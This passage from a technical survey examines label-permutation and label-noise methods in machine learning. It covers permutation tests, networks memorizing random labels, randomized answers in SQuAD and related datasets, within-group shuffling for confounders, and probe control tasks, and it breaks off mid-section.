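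Shinoda and colleagues suspect that damaged text is too unnatural to teach a model anything about normal text. A model can meet the new goal by learning to recognize damage, and still answer undamaged questions by the same rule as before. This might also explain why RoBERTa failed on those two datasets in particular. Štefánik and colleagues had suspected that both datasets mostly test how a model handles unusual formatting. A model trained to be unsure about odd-looking text may have treated the passages in them as damaged.

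Training on shuffled sentences seems to have caused most of the drop on NaturalQuestions, since that training alone cut RoBERTa's score there to 17.5%. Shuffling sentences is also the mildest of the four kinds of damage. Without special training, RoBERTa still got 87.3% on SQuAD passages with shuffled sentences, and people got 53.2%, far more than on any other kind of damage. The sentence with the answer is still in the passage, so the training had often taught the model to be unsure about questions it could answer.

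## Permuting the training labels: designs and results

Removing nouns or shuffling words damages the inputs but leaves the labels unchanged. Researchers can also keep every sentence intact and train a new model on wrong labels. They have done this for several purposes, and most of the designs weren't meant to find shortcuts.

### The classical permutation test

Computational biologists often shuffle labels to check whether a classifier has found anything real. A study may have thousands of measurements on only a few dozen patients, and a flexible classifier can usually find some pattern that separates the sick from the healthy, even if it is a coincidence. Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, examined this check, which works as follows:

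1. Train and test the classifier with the real labels, and record its error rate.
2. Shuffle the labels among the examples.
3. Train a new classifier on the shuffled labels, and measure its error against the shuffled labels as well.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The resulting error rates, called the null distribution, show what to expect when the inputs have nothing to do with the labels.

Arias, Arratia and Duarte-López (2017), in *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests*, give the formula for the p-value. With *k* shuffles,

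p = (number of shuffles with an error rate no higher than the real one + 1) / (k + 1).

Suppose a classifier mislabels 30% of the examples when the labels are real. Over 99 shuffles of the labels, its error rate is usually near 50%, but twice it is 30% or lower. Then p = (2 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.03, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The added 1 counts the real labels as one more arrangement, so 99 shuffles cannot give a p below 0.01. The machine learning library scikit-learn includes the test, and an example in its documentation uses 1,000 shuffles.

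A low p-value doesn't mean that a classifier is good. Arias and colleagues ran 2,331 experiments with eight kinds of classifier on 65 datasets, and rated each result good, neutral or poor by its p-value and again by its F1 score. The two ratings disagreed in about half of the experiments. In 182 of them the p-value was good and the F1 score was poor, which can happen when a dataset is large enough for a weak link to be statistically significant. The opposite happened in 13. A classifier that always gives the most common label has the same error rate every time the labels are shuffled, so its p-value is 1 however high it scores.

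A low p-value also doesn't show whether a model learned the intended task or an artifact, because both link the inputs to the labels. Gururangan and colleagues' fastText classifier labeled 67% of SNLI's hypotheses correctly without the premises, so it would pass this test easily.

Ojala and Garriga studied a second test, which shuffles the values of each feature separately among examples with the same label. Each feature still predicts the label as well as before, but the features no longer appear in their original combinations. A classifier that does as well on the shuffled data as on the original probably isn't using combinations of features.

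In NLI research, "permutation" can also mean reordering the training examples. In *When data permutations are pathological*, Schluter and Varab (2018) reordered SNLI and MultiNLI but kept each pair's label. Compared with the original order, accuracy fell by roughly 3–4% for SNLI and 1–6% for MultiNLI.

### Networks that memorize random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much a neural network can memorize. They replaced every training label in CIFAR10, a collection of small images in ten classes, with a random one. The table gives accuracy in percent. An MLP is a simple network with one or more layers between input and output.

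| Network | Random labels, training images | Random labels, test images | True labels, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 100.0 | 9.8 | 85.8 |
| AlexNet | 99.8 | 9.9 | 76.1 |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 100.0 | 10.5 | 52.4 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 99.3 | 10.6 | 50.5 |

Training accuracy measures how well a network reproduces the labels it trained on, whether or not they are correct. When the labels are random, the network can reproduce them only by memorizing individual images. Test accuracy measures what the network learned about the task, and with random labels it stayed at about 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger network still fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

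The result was a problem for the usual explanation of why networks work on new data, which is that a network can represent only a limited range of rules, so a rule that fits many training examples is probably right. One measure of this range, Rademacher complexity, is how closely the best available rule can match labels drawn by coin flip, averaged over many draws. It is near 0 for a very restricted model and 1 for a model that can match any labels. Zhang and colleagues' networks are close to 1, where the theory no longer guarantees anything about test performance. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) puts the argument in terms of the gap between training and test error. If the networks could represent only simple rules, the gap would have to stay small and random labels would produce high error in both, but only the test error was high.

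Zhang and colleagues also randomized only part of the CIFAR10 labels. The networks fitted the whole training set at every level of noise. Test error rose gradually with the noise and reached chance level only when all the labels were random. The networks had therefore memorized the wrong labels and still learned something from the correct ones.

These experiments show that a network can memorize when there is nothing else to learn, but not how much it memorizes in normal training. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) measured this. An image network was trained on ImageNet's true labels, with an extra output layer trained to predict a fixed random label for each image. Errors on the random labels changed only the extra layer. By the end of training, this layer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly.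 It failed on an untrained network, so the information that distinguishes individual images must have come from the network's normal training.

Memorization wasn't always harmful. When Becker and colleagues penalized it, test accuracy rose by 1.5 points on ImageNet but fell on CIFAR-100, a smaller dataset on which they used a different network.

### Random answers in question answering

In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) used wrong labels to look for shortcuts. They fine-tuned BERT on five datasets in which the answer to a question is either a span of a passage or "unanswerable". SQuAD 2.0, for example, adds about 50,000 unanswerable questions to the original SQuAD.

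In each training set, they chose 10%, 50% or 90% of the answerable questions and replaced the answer with a random string of the same length from the same passage. The string could not overlap with the right answer. In their example, the answer to a question about a Norse leader changes from "Rollo" to "succeeding". They didn't alter the unanswerable questions, and they tested every model on the original test questions. The table shows F1, in percent, on the answerable test questions.

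| Dataset | Average passage, words | No random answers | 10% random | 50% random | 90% random | Share of original F1 kept at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 120 | 78.5 | 77.1 | 73.9 | 32.1 | 41 |
| NaturalQuestions | 96 | 70.6 | 68.1 | 60.5 | 19.4 | 27 |
| NewsQA | 709 | 56.3 | 50.8 | 30.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| QuAC | 395 | 20.3 | 16.4 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1 |
| TriviaQA | 746 | 46.8 | 36.6 | 10.9 | 0.0 | 0 |

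Sen and Saffari treat a small loss at 10% as a good sign, because a sound model should tolerate some annotation errors. At 90%, they call SQuAD and NaturalQuestions "suspiciously robust". They don't say where between those levels robustness becomes suspicious, and SQuAD's 94% retention of its original F1 at 50% could fall on either side. Their argument about the 90% results has four steps, of which they leave the third unstated:

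1. A randomly chosen string gives no information about how to answer the question.
2. BERT still answers many SQuAD and NaturalQuestions items correctly after training on 90% random strings.
3. BERT can't have learned reading comprehension from such training data.
4. Some of the test questions must therefore be trivial, meaning that a model can answer them without reading comprehension.

The first step is almost true. The random strings show how long answers tend to be, and because they never overlap with the right answer, they mark every part of the passage except that answer. But neither clue is likely to help much.

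The third step is the weak one. About two thirds of the 130,319 training questions in SQuAD 2.0, or roughly 87,000, are answerable. Randomizing 90% of their answers leaves about 8,700 correct, and a model may be able to learn from these if the wrong answers are too scattered to reinforce each other. Zhang and colleagues' image networks also learned from the correct labels in a partly random set. BERT had already been pretrained, so it didn't have to learn English from those 8,700 answers.

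The scores near zero are also hard to interpret. A model that picked spans at random would sometimes include a word of the right answer, and random guessing gets 4.3% F1 on the original SQuAD. The 0.0 for TriviaQA therefore suggests that the model called nearly every question unanswerable. This would be natural to learn from the training data, since "unanswerable" was the only label that remained reliable.

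Passage length may have added to the effect. BERT read at most 384 word pieces at a time, so it processed long passages in parts, and the usual training procedure treats any part without the marked answer as having no answer. The two datasets on which the models kept much of their score also have the shortest passages. Sen and Saffari report this experiment only for answerable questions, so the results don't show how often the models declined to answer. The differences between the datasets may reflect passage length and unanswerable questions as much as how many questions are trivial.

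Another experiment by Sen and Saffari gives better evidence that some questions are trivial. They wrote a rule that uses only the first word of the question and picks the first person in the passage for "who", the first date for "when", and so on. It got 30.0% F1 on SQuAD and 35.9% on NaturalQuestions, compared with 75.6% and 73.5% for normally trained BERT. Some of the rule's score could come from unanswerable questions whose passages contain no suitable name or date. Still, the rule involves no reading comprehension, so the questions it answers correctly don't require any.

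They also compare label noise with small changes to the test questions. The SQuAD model scored 73.9% with half of its training answers randomized, while the normally trained model scored 69.5% when they added words such as "really" to the test questions. These scores exaggerate the difference, because only the second includes unanswerable questions. Relative to the matching baselines, scores fell by 4.6 points with randomized answers and 6.1 points with added words.

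Randomizing the answers would have left one artifact in SQuAD fully intact. In its training set, 85% of questions with "n't" and 89% of those with "never" are unanswerable. When Sen and Saffari negated the test questions, the SQuAD model gave the original answer less than 3% of the time, while the other models did so between 48% and 94% of the time. They attribute this difference to the artifact rather than to an understanding of negation. Randomizing only the answerable questions doesn't change which questions are labeled unanswerable, so a model could still learn to treat questions with "never" as unanswerable.

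### Shuffling labels within groups

A full shuffle breaks an artifact's link to the labels too, so the result can't show whether a model would have learned a shortcut from the real labels. Researchers can keep the shortcut and remove the task by shuffling labels only among examples that have the same value of the shortcut feature. The table illustrates this with eight made-up NLI pairs, four with "not" in the hypothesis and four without, and uses only two labels for simplicity.

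| | Premise | Hypothesis | True label | Shuffled across all pairs | Shuffled within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A man is asleep on a bench. | The man is **not** sleeping. | contradiction | entailment | contradiction |
| 2 | A woman is playing a violin. | The woman is **not** holding anything. | contradiction | contradiction | entailment |
| 3 | Two dogs are running along a beach. | The dogs are **not** moving. | contradiction | entailment | contradiction |
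| 4 | A boy is sitting on the floor. | The boy is **not** standing. | entailment | contradiction | contradiction |
| 5 | A girl is eating an apple. | The girl is eating fruit. | entailment | contradiction | entailment |
| 6 | Three men are repairing a roof. | Some people are working. | entailment | entailment | contradiction |
| 7 | A cat is lying on a red sofa. | An animal is on a sofa. | entailment | contradiction | entailment |
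| 8 | A child is wearing a blue hat. | The child's head is bare. | contradiction | entailment | entailment |

The shortcut is to answer "contradiction" if the hypothesis contains "not" and "entailment" otherwise. It is right for six of the eight pairs, or 75%. Shuffling the labels within each group still leaves three contradictions and one entailment in the "not" group, and three entailments and one contradiction in the other, so the shortcut still matches six of the eight labels.

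The true relation between the sentences matches fewer. Each of the three contradictions in the "not" group has a 3/4 chance of receiving the label "contradiction", and the one entailment has a 1/4 chance of receiving "entailment", so the expected number of matches is 3 × 3/4 + 1 × 1/4 = 2.5. The other group also averages 2.5, for a total of five out of eight. On average, then, the two rules match the following percentages of the training labels:

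| Training labels | The "not" shortcut | The true relation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75 | 100 |
| Shuffled across all pairs | 50 | 50 |
| Shuffled within groups | 75 | 62.5 |

In a large dataset with these proportions, a model trained on labels shuffled within groups does best by predicting the label from whether "not" appears. It would then score 75% on a clean test, compared with 50% after a full shuffle. The shortcut can therefore add 25 points even if the model never compares the sentences.

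However, a high score on the clean test doesn't prove that the model learned the shortcut. The true relation still matches 62.5% of the shuffled labels, which is above chance, because most pairs with "not" really are contradictions. A model that overlooked "not" as a clue but was already good at comparing sentences could learn this weaker link and then score 100% on the clean test. Pairs 4 and 8 distinguish the two cases because a model that follows "not" gets both wrong, while a model that compares the sentences gets both right.

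The method also tests only the clue that defines the groups. For example, shuffling labels within the group without "not" breaks the link between "nobody" and contradiction, so a model can no longer rely on "nobody" as a clue. Like a partial-input baseline, the method shows what a model can learn from the data, but a model trained on the original labels might never use "not" as a shortcut.

### Where researchers use within-group shuffling

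Medical researchers use this method to deal with confounders, variables such as age that can create a misleading link between measurements and a diagnosis. An early example in machine learning is a 2017 brain-imaging study, *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds*. Its permutation test shuffled the target values within each gender in one dataset and within each scanning site in another. If the model does better with the real values than with the shuffled ones, it must have learned something besides gender or site.

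In *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding*, Chaibub Neto (2018) extended the method to measure the confounder's influence. Unlike in the NLI example, he shuffled the labels within groups in the test set as well as the training set. He used AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, which is 0.5 for guessing. In one simulation, the confounder was strong and the disease affected the measurements. AUC was 0.98 with the real labels and about 0.9 with the shuffled labels. In another, the disease did not affect the measurements. The classifier's AUC was still 0.75, but this was no better than with shuffled labels (p = 0.59), so it had learned only the confounder.

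In *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2018) shuffled labels in a phone-based study of Parkinson's disease, where classifiers used motion-sensor recordings of people walking. The patients were mostly older than the healthy participants, and age also affects how people walk. With the real labels, AUC was above 0.81. When the researchers shuffled labels within six groups defined by age and gender, AUC was still about 0.7. Much of the score could therefore have come from recognizing older people. When they matched patients with healthy participants of similar age and gender, AUC with shuffled labels fell to about 0.5.

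They corrected the original score for confounding and got an AUC of about 0.66. But a follow-up paper by the same group, Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019), in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, showed that within-group shuffling can overstate the confounder's share. In a simple linear model, let *a* be the confounder's effect on the measurement, *b* its link to the disease, and *d* the disease's own effect on the measurement. The confounder contributes *ab* to the association between the measurement and the disease. The average association after within-group shuffling is

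ab + db².

With a = 0.3, b = 0.5 and d = 0.4, the confounder contributes 0.15, but the shuffled data gives 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. The estimate is right only if the disease has no effect of its own or there is no confounding. The extra 0.10 arises because the shuffled labels still agree with the true ones more often than chance, which is also the source of the 62.5% in the NLI example. *Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems* (2019) describes this problem too and tests the method on a variable that has no influence on the measurements.

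Chaibub Neto and colleagues exempt purely associational tasks, such as image recognition, from their warning. The arithmetic of the eight pairs shows that some information about the true labels also survives in NLI, even though NLI might seem to be one of these tasks. This probably matters less than in the Parkinson's study, because a model can read the word "not" directly but has to infer a person's age from the way they walk.

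Within-group shuffling is better justified as a test of whether a model has learned anything beyond the confounder. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that it is valid for a confounder with separate categories because, if the inputs and labels are unrelated within each category, every shuffle within the categories is equally likely. Features such as hypothesis length or word overlap have many possible values, so the groups are either tiny or too broad. In the Parkinson's data, splitting age into two ranges hid a good part of its influence. Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, avoid groups by making some rearrangements more likely than others, so that the shuffled values keep their relationship to the confounder. This requires a good estimate of that relationship.

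Other tests apply the same idea to the predictions of a trained model. Spisak (2022) introduced one in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*. It checks whether predictions still depend on the confounder among cases with the same true value. The brain-imaging study *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* uses it alongside a second test of whether the confounder alone drives the predictions. For NLI, an equivalent of Spisak's test would check whether a model labels true contradictions correctly more often when they contain "not".

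### Testing a trained model for word biases

Serrano and colleagues found that models do better on examples where a word comes with its usual label. To check whether the difference could be luck, they used a similar test, in which they shuffled which test items counted as right and wrong but kept the labels and the number of right answers the same.

Suppose ten items contain a certain word, six with its usual label and four with an unusual one, and the model gets seven right, including all six usual ones. If the seven right answers were spread at random over the ten items, the chance that all six usual items would be among them is

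C(6, 6) × C(4, 1) / C(10, 7) = 4/120 ≈ 0.033.

This covers every possible shuffle, so the researchers don't have to draw random ones or retrain the model.

The study pooled about 50 words per label and tested three RoBERTa models on each dataset. For SNLI, p was at most about 2 × 10⁻²³. Reweighting the training data raised p to around 10⁻¹⁴, which is still very strong evidence of a difference. The results for QNLI, where the model has to say whether a sentence answers a question, were much less clear, with p-values of 0.006, 0.024 and 0.053. But an LSTM, an older kind of network, had a p-value of 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ when trained on the same QNLI data without pretraining. Pretraining may have made RoBERTa less dependent on the clues in QNLI, although the two models also differ in size and design.

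The p-values don't measure how large a bias is, because they also depend on the number of test items. Even a model without any bias might do worse on items with unusual labels, because those items may be harder or more often mislabeled. In SNLI, for example, the word "favorite" usually goes with the neutral label, since a photo rarely shows what someone's favorite thing is. Serrano and colleagues suspect that some of the exceptions are of low quality.

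Ravuru and Srivastava partly avoid this problem by checking whether a model's wrong answers favor the label associated with a surface pattern. Difficulty alone would not obviously bias the errors toward that label.

### Random labels as a baseline for probes

Researchers also use random labels to check probes, the small classifiers they train on a model's internal representations to find out what information these contain. A probe might predict whether each word is a noun or a verb. If it succeeds, the representations may contain grammatical information, or the probe may have memorized each word's usual part of speech.

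To tell these apart, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, created a control task in which they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags. A word keeps its tag in every sentence, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can only learn them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random ones. The table shows results, in percent, for ELMo, a language model from 2018.

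| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes predict real tags almost equally well, but the one with 1,000 hidden units predicts random tags nearly as well as real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar.

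These accuracies come from held-out sentences. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on new images had to be at chance, because each image had its own random label. In a control task, a word from the training sentences keeps its random tag in new ones, so a probe that memorizes the tags can score far above chance on text it hasn't seen. Random labels prevent learning only if no pattern connects them to the inputs, and here the word's identity is such a pattern.

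*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes the control task for being too simple. A lookup table with no learned parameters can do as well on it as any method, by returning the tag each word had in training and the most common tag for any new word. Predicting real parts of speech is harder, since a word like "run" can be a noun or a verb.

Random-tag accuracy also depends on the representations being probed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a similar control task fell substantially when a trained language model was replaced with one that had random weights. The trained model's representations had evidently made it easier to identify the words. Low selectivity can thus result from representations in which word identity is easy to read, as well as from a probe that memorizes well. Hewitt and Liang saw signs of this in ELMo. Probes on its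 first layer were slightly more accurate on real tags than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). They suggest that the first layer makes the identity of each word easier to recover. Despite these problems, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, presents control tasks as a baseline for probe accuracy.

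## Why a model can learn from mostly wrong labels without a shortcut

In their argument about SQuAD, Sen and Saffari assume that BERT can't learn reading comprehension when 90% of the training answers are random strings. Whether it can depends on how the wrong answers are spread as well as how many there are. If wrong labels are spread evenly, the right label can still be the most common one even when most labels are wrong.

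### How long the true label stays ahead

Suppose a task has *K* labels, and researchers redraw a share *r* of the training labels with every label equally likely. Each label then gets *r*/*K* from the redraw, and the true label also keeps the untouched share. Among examples with the same true label,

share with the true label = (1 − r) + r/K

share with any one other label = r/K.

When researchers redraw a fraction *r* of the labels at random, the true label's share exceeds every other label's by 1 − *r*, so it stays the most common until they have redrawn all the labels. In NLI, which has three labels, redrawing 90% leaves the true label on 40% of the examples (10% that were not redrawn and 30% that were redrawn to the same label) and each of the other two on 30%. The true label is still the most common, even though 60% of the labels are wrong.

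In some experiments the replacement always differs from the true label. If *e* is the share of labels replaced, the true label appears on 1 − *e* of the examples in a class and each other label on *e*/(*K* − 1), so the true label is the most common as long as *e* is below (*K* − 1)/*K*. This matches the earlier limit, since redrawing a share *r* makes only *r*(*K* − 1)/*K* of the labels wrong. With 1,000 classes the limit is 99.9%, and *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) calculates that an ideal classifier would lose accuracy on clean test data only above that limit.

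Errors that follow a fixed rule are much more harmful than random ones. If a fraction *e* of cats are mislabeled, all as "dog", then a fraction 1 − *e* keep the true label, which is the most common one only while *e* is below 50%, however many labels there are. Above 50%, a model that learns the most common label learns to label cats "dog". The table gives all figures in percent.

| Number of labels | True label's share, 90% redrawn | Each other label's share | Limit, errors spread evenly | Limit, errors all go to one label |
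|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 | 45 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 40 | 30 | 66.7 | 50 |
| 10 | 19 | 9 | 90 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 10.09 | 0.09 | 99.9 | 50 |

Uneven errors can also change a model's answers well below these limits. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) gives the formula for two labels. Let *η* be the true probability that an example is positive, *α* the share of positives with a wrong label, and *β* the share of negatives with a wrong label. The probability that the example carries a positive label is

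(1 − α − β)η + β.

When *α* and *β* are equal and below 50%, this probability is above one half exactly when *η* is, so the best answer never changes. But suppose 40% of positives have a wrong label and no negatives do. An example with a 70% chance of being positive then gets a positive label only 42% of the time, so a model that learned this would call it negative. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) proves that, given unlimited data, deep classifiers reach the best possible accuracy despite evenly spread errors up to the limit, but that performance worsens as the errors become more uneven.

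### How training averages out the errors

These shares describe many examples together, but a single training example has only one label and nothing to indicate whether it is right. A model can benefit from the true label's lead only if it treats similar examples alike, so that their labels combine.

The loss, which is the penalty that training minimizes, shows how this works. If *L*(*k*) is the penalty when the label is *k*, the average penalty on an example after a share *r* of the labels has been redrawn is

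(1 − r) × L(true label) + (r/K) × [L(1) + L(2) + … + L(K)].

For some losses, the sum in brackets is the same whatever the model answers, so the noise adds only a constant and the model that was best with clean labels is still best. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proved this for any error rate below (*K* − 1)/*K*. With cross-entropy, the usual loss, the sum varies and is smallest when the model gives every label the same probability. Random labels therefore make the model less confident without favoring any particular wrong answer.

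Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested how far this goes with image networks by adding randomly labeled images to a fixed set of correctly labeled ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they added up to 100 random labels for every clean one. At that level, only about 11 in every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 by chance, yet a small convolutional network got 91% of the test digits right. On CIFAR-10, a larger network scored 85% with ten random labels per clean one. A perceptron, the simplest network they tried, scored only 40% on the noisiest version of MNIST, though that is four times chance.

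They suggest that when the network averages its weight changes over a batch of examples, the effects of random labels roughly cancel out while those of correct labels add up. Larger batches made the network more robust, which is consistent with this explanation. They also simulated an infinitely large batch by training on the average penalty directly, and accuracy no longer fell as the noise increased.

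Averaging needs enough correct labels. Suppose a class has *c* clean labels and *α* random ones for each of them, or *c*(1 + *α*) in all. The true label leads any other by about *c*, and luck typically moves that lead by about √(2*c*(1 + *α*)/*K*). The ratio of the two is

√(cK / (2(1 + α))),

so the number of clean labels has to grow in proportion to 1 + *α* to keep the true label equally clear. Going from 10 random labels per clean one to 50 should therefore require about 51/11, or 4.6, times as many. Rolnick and colleagues needed 2,000 clean labels for 90% accuracy on MNIST in the first case and 10,000 in the second, five times as many.

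They also made some wrong labels more common than others. With 20 noisy labels per clean one, models performed about as well as they did with evenly spread errors, until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the true one.

None of these networks was pretrained. The study didn't test whether they used shortcuts, but the random labels can't have taught them the digits, and the correct labels were enough to explain their scores.

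### Clean patterns first, errors later

Zhang and colleagues' networks eventually memorized every wrong label, so the result of a noise test also depends on when training stops. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, followed BERT through this process on a task in which it has to mark the names of people, places and organizations. They permuted up to half of the training labels and found three phases:

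1. **Fitting.** BERT learns patterns that hold across many examples, and its scores on both the noisy training data and clean validation data rise quickly.
2. **Settling.** Both scores level off. BERT ignores the wrong labels and gives the right answer for those words.
3. **Memorization.** BERT learns the wrong labels one by one. Its training score rises and its validation score falls.

With 30% noise, BERT's validation score in the settling phase was only 0.9% lower than with clean labels. The wrong labels also had high training loss, and a simple clustering of the losses identified them with an F1 above 90%. RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two related models, went through the same phases. A network with BERT's design but no pretraining had no settling phase and was less robust, so Tänzer and colleagues credit pretraining for most of the effect. However, learning from common patterns makes rare labels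 harder to learn, and BERT needed about 25 examples of a rare label before it ever predicted it.

In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models trained on sums with some wrong answers first learned to give the correct answers, even for the mislabeled sums. By step 4,000, their accuracy on the mislabeled sums was about 100%, although the correct answers to those sums had never appeared in training. By the end of training, the models had memorized the wrong answers but still solved new sums almost perfectly.

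Models don't always learn the general pattern before they memorize wrong labels. *NoiseBench* (2024) compared simulated errors with real annotation mistakes in marking names. Models delayed memorizing the simulated errors but began to fit the real ones immediately. Real mistakes may follow patterns in the text, which would make them easier to learn than random ones. Robustness to shuffled labels is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust to annotators' mistakes.

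Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, also saw networks memorize wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones. They trained small networks from scratch to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Each update used the whole training set, which may explain the different order, because wrong labels can then produce a stronger training signal per example than correct ones.

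The same experiment offers the best evidence that a model can learn the intended rule from mostly wrong labels. The training set contained half of the 12,769 possible sums, and in the hardest condition 80% of the training sums had wrong answers. The trained network answered new sums poorly. But Liu and Lu knew from earlier mathematical work that a network can solve this task with periodic weights, so they looked for that pattern. For each neuron, they found the strongest frequency in its output weights, kept that frequency in all its weights, and removed the rest. The filtered network solved new sums almost perfectly, and the removed part mainly stored the wrong answers.

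The filter keeps only periodic patterns, but the known solution also requires a particular relation between the positions of the waves in a neuron's input and output weights. The filter doesn't impose that relation, and the trained weights approximately had it. The network itself had therefore learned addition, but the memorized errors hid this. Such a task has no equivalent of the word "not", so a shortcut is an unlikely explanation. A model can learn a rule from noisy training and still score poorly because it has also memorized the errors.

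### SQuAD with 90% random answers

SQuAD 2.0 passages average 120 words and its answers average three. A 120-word passage contains 118 three-word spans, five of which include at least one word of the right answer, counting the answer itself. Sen and Saffari drew their random strings from the rest, so each wrong span has about a

90% / 113 ≈ 0.8%

chance of being the training label, compared with 10% for the right one. The right span is over 12 times as likely as any single wrong one. It would keep its lead until about 99% of the answers were wrong.

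Each question appears with only one answer, so BERT has to learn from many questions that spans which answer the question are marked more often than others. About 8,700 correct answers support that rule, and the random spans don't support a competing one. BERT also trained for only two passes over the data, which probably left it little time to memorize the errors. A model that learned some reading comprehension should therefore score well above zero.

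BERT's F1 on answerable questions fell from 78.5% to 32.1%. One reason may be that the model learned to abstain, because "unanswerable" remained a reliable label while correct spans became rare.

Suppose BERT has found the right span and thinks that the question is answerable with probability *q*. If a share *s* of the answerable questions still have correct training answers, the right span is the label with probability *sq*, and "unanswerable" is the label with probability 1 − *q*. The span wins only if

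sq > 1 − q, or q > 1/(1 + s).

| Random answers, % | Certainty BERT needs before it answers, % | BERT's F1 on answerable questions, % |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 78.5 |
| 10 | 53 | 77.1 |
| 50 | 67 | 73.9 |
| 90 | 91 | 32.1 |

The required certainty rises slowly up to 50% noise and then jumps, and BERT's score falls slowly and then sharply at the same point. This doesn't prove that abstention caused the drop, because BERT also had fewer correct answers to learn from. But a model that gave an 85% probability that a question had an answer, and could locate that answer, would still have scored zero at 90% noise. Repeating the experiment on the original SQuAD, which has no unanswerable questions, would remove this confound.

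The experiment also lacks a control in which BERT trains on only the correctly labeled tenth of the answerable questions, about 8,700, and a tenth of the unanswerable ones. If this model scored at least as high as the one trained on the noisy set, the correct answers alone would explain the 32.1%. If it scored lower, the noisy examples must have contributed something, such as information about the usual length of an answer.

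It isn't obvious how well BERT would do if trained on only the clean tenth. *Few-Shot Question Answering by Pretraining Span Selection* (2021) found that standard fine-tuning fails with very few examples, but that a model pretrained to select spans gets surprisingly good results from about a hundred. The clean tenth has nearly 90 times as many examples. Even a high score wouldn't show how BERT answers the questions, since it could learn a shortcut from clean examples too.

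### Wrong labels compared with missing ones

In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) fine-tuned another model, Laya, which picks one of several given answers to a question about a message, such as which department should handle it. A language model wrote the messages and labels. Khan and Misri trained Laya on clean subsets of different sizes and on the full set with some labels replaced. For errors between easily confused answers, the replacement was always the wrong answer that models trained on clean labels most often favored.

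| Training data | Unaltered labels | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0 | 69.4 |
| Clean subset | 564 | 79.8 |
| Clean subset | 1,413 | 84.8 |
| Clean subset | 2,108 | 87.0 |
| Full set, clean | 2,818 | 86.9 |
| Full set, 10% wrong, spread evenly | 2,555 | 86.7 |
| Full set, 20% wrong, spread evenly | 2,270 | 83.5 |
| Full set, 20% wrong, confusable pairs | 2,270 | 79.4 |
| Full set, 40% wrong, spread evenly | 1,715 | 78.1 |

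With 20% of the labels wrong, Laya lost 3.4 points when the errors were spread evenly and 7.4 when they followed confusable pairs. The model trained on 40% wrong labels had 1,715 correct ones but did worse than a model trained on only 564 clean examples, so the wrong labels did more damage than leaving those examples out. Rolnick and colleagues found the opposite, that losing correct labels hurts more than adding wrong ones, but they used much larger training sets. If wrong answers were as harmful in SQuAD as for Laya, BERT would score higher when trained on the clean tenth alone than on the noisy set, and there would be no excess score for trivial questions to explain.

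Laya got 69.4% right before any fine-tuning (first row of the table), so most of the 78.1% it scored after fine-tuning on 40% wrong labels was there from the start. Fine-tuning on clean labels added 17.5 points, and fine-tuning on the noisy labels added 8.7, about half as much. Comparing 78.1% only with the chance level would overestimate what the model had learned from the noisy data.

Most of these results come from single training runs. The researchers chose the confusable pairs using the test items, which may exaggerate the harm. They didn't try pairing each answer with a random wrong one, so the extra loss could come from the similarity of the paired answers or from each answer's errors all going to a single wrong answer. Rolnick and colleagues' results favor the second explanation, since errors concentrated on easily confused digits were slightly less harmful than errors concentrated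 on random ones.

Khan and Misri also trained a classifier that only counts words and short character sequences. It lost 6.9 points with 20% evenly spread errors and 19.5 points with 40%, about twice as much as Laya. If surviving noise were a sign of relying on surface patterns, this classifier should have been very robust. The comparison isn't perfect, because the classifier had no pretraining, and words are often legitimate evidence of what a message is about.

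*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) covers three language models and three tasks. The wrong label was the opposite sentiment in sentiment classification, the answer to a random other question in question answering (on the original SQuAD), and an unrelated French sentence in English-to-French translation. The table shows the score after clean fine-tuning and the change, in points, at each noise level. Scores are accuracy for sentiment, F1 for question answering, and BLEU (overlap with a reference translation) for translation.

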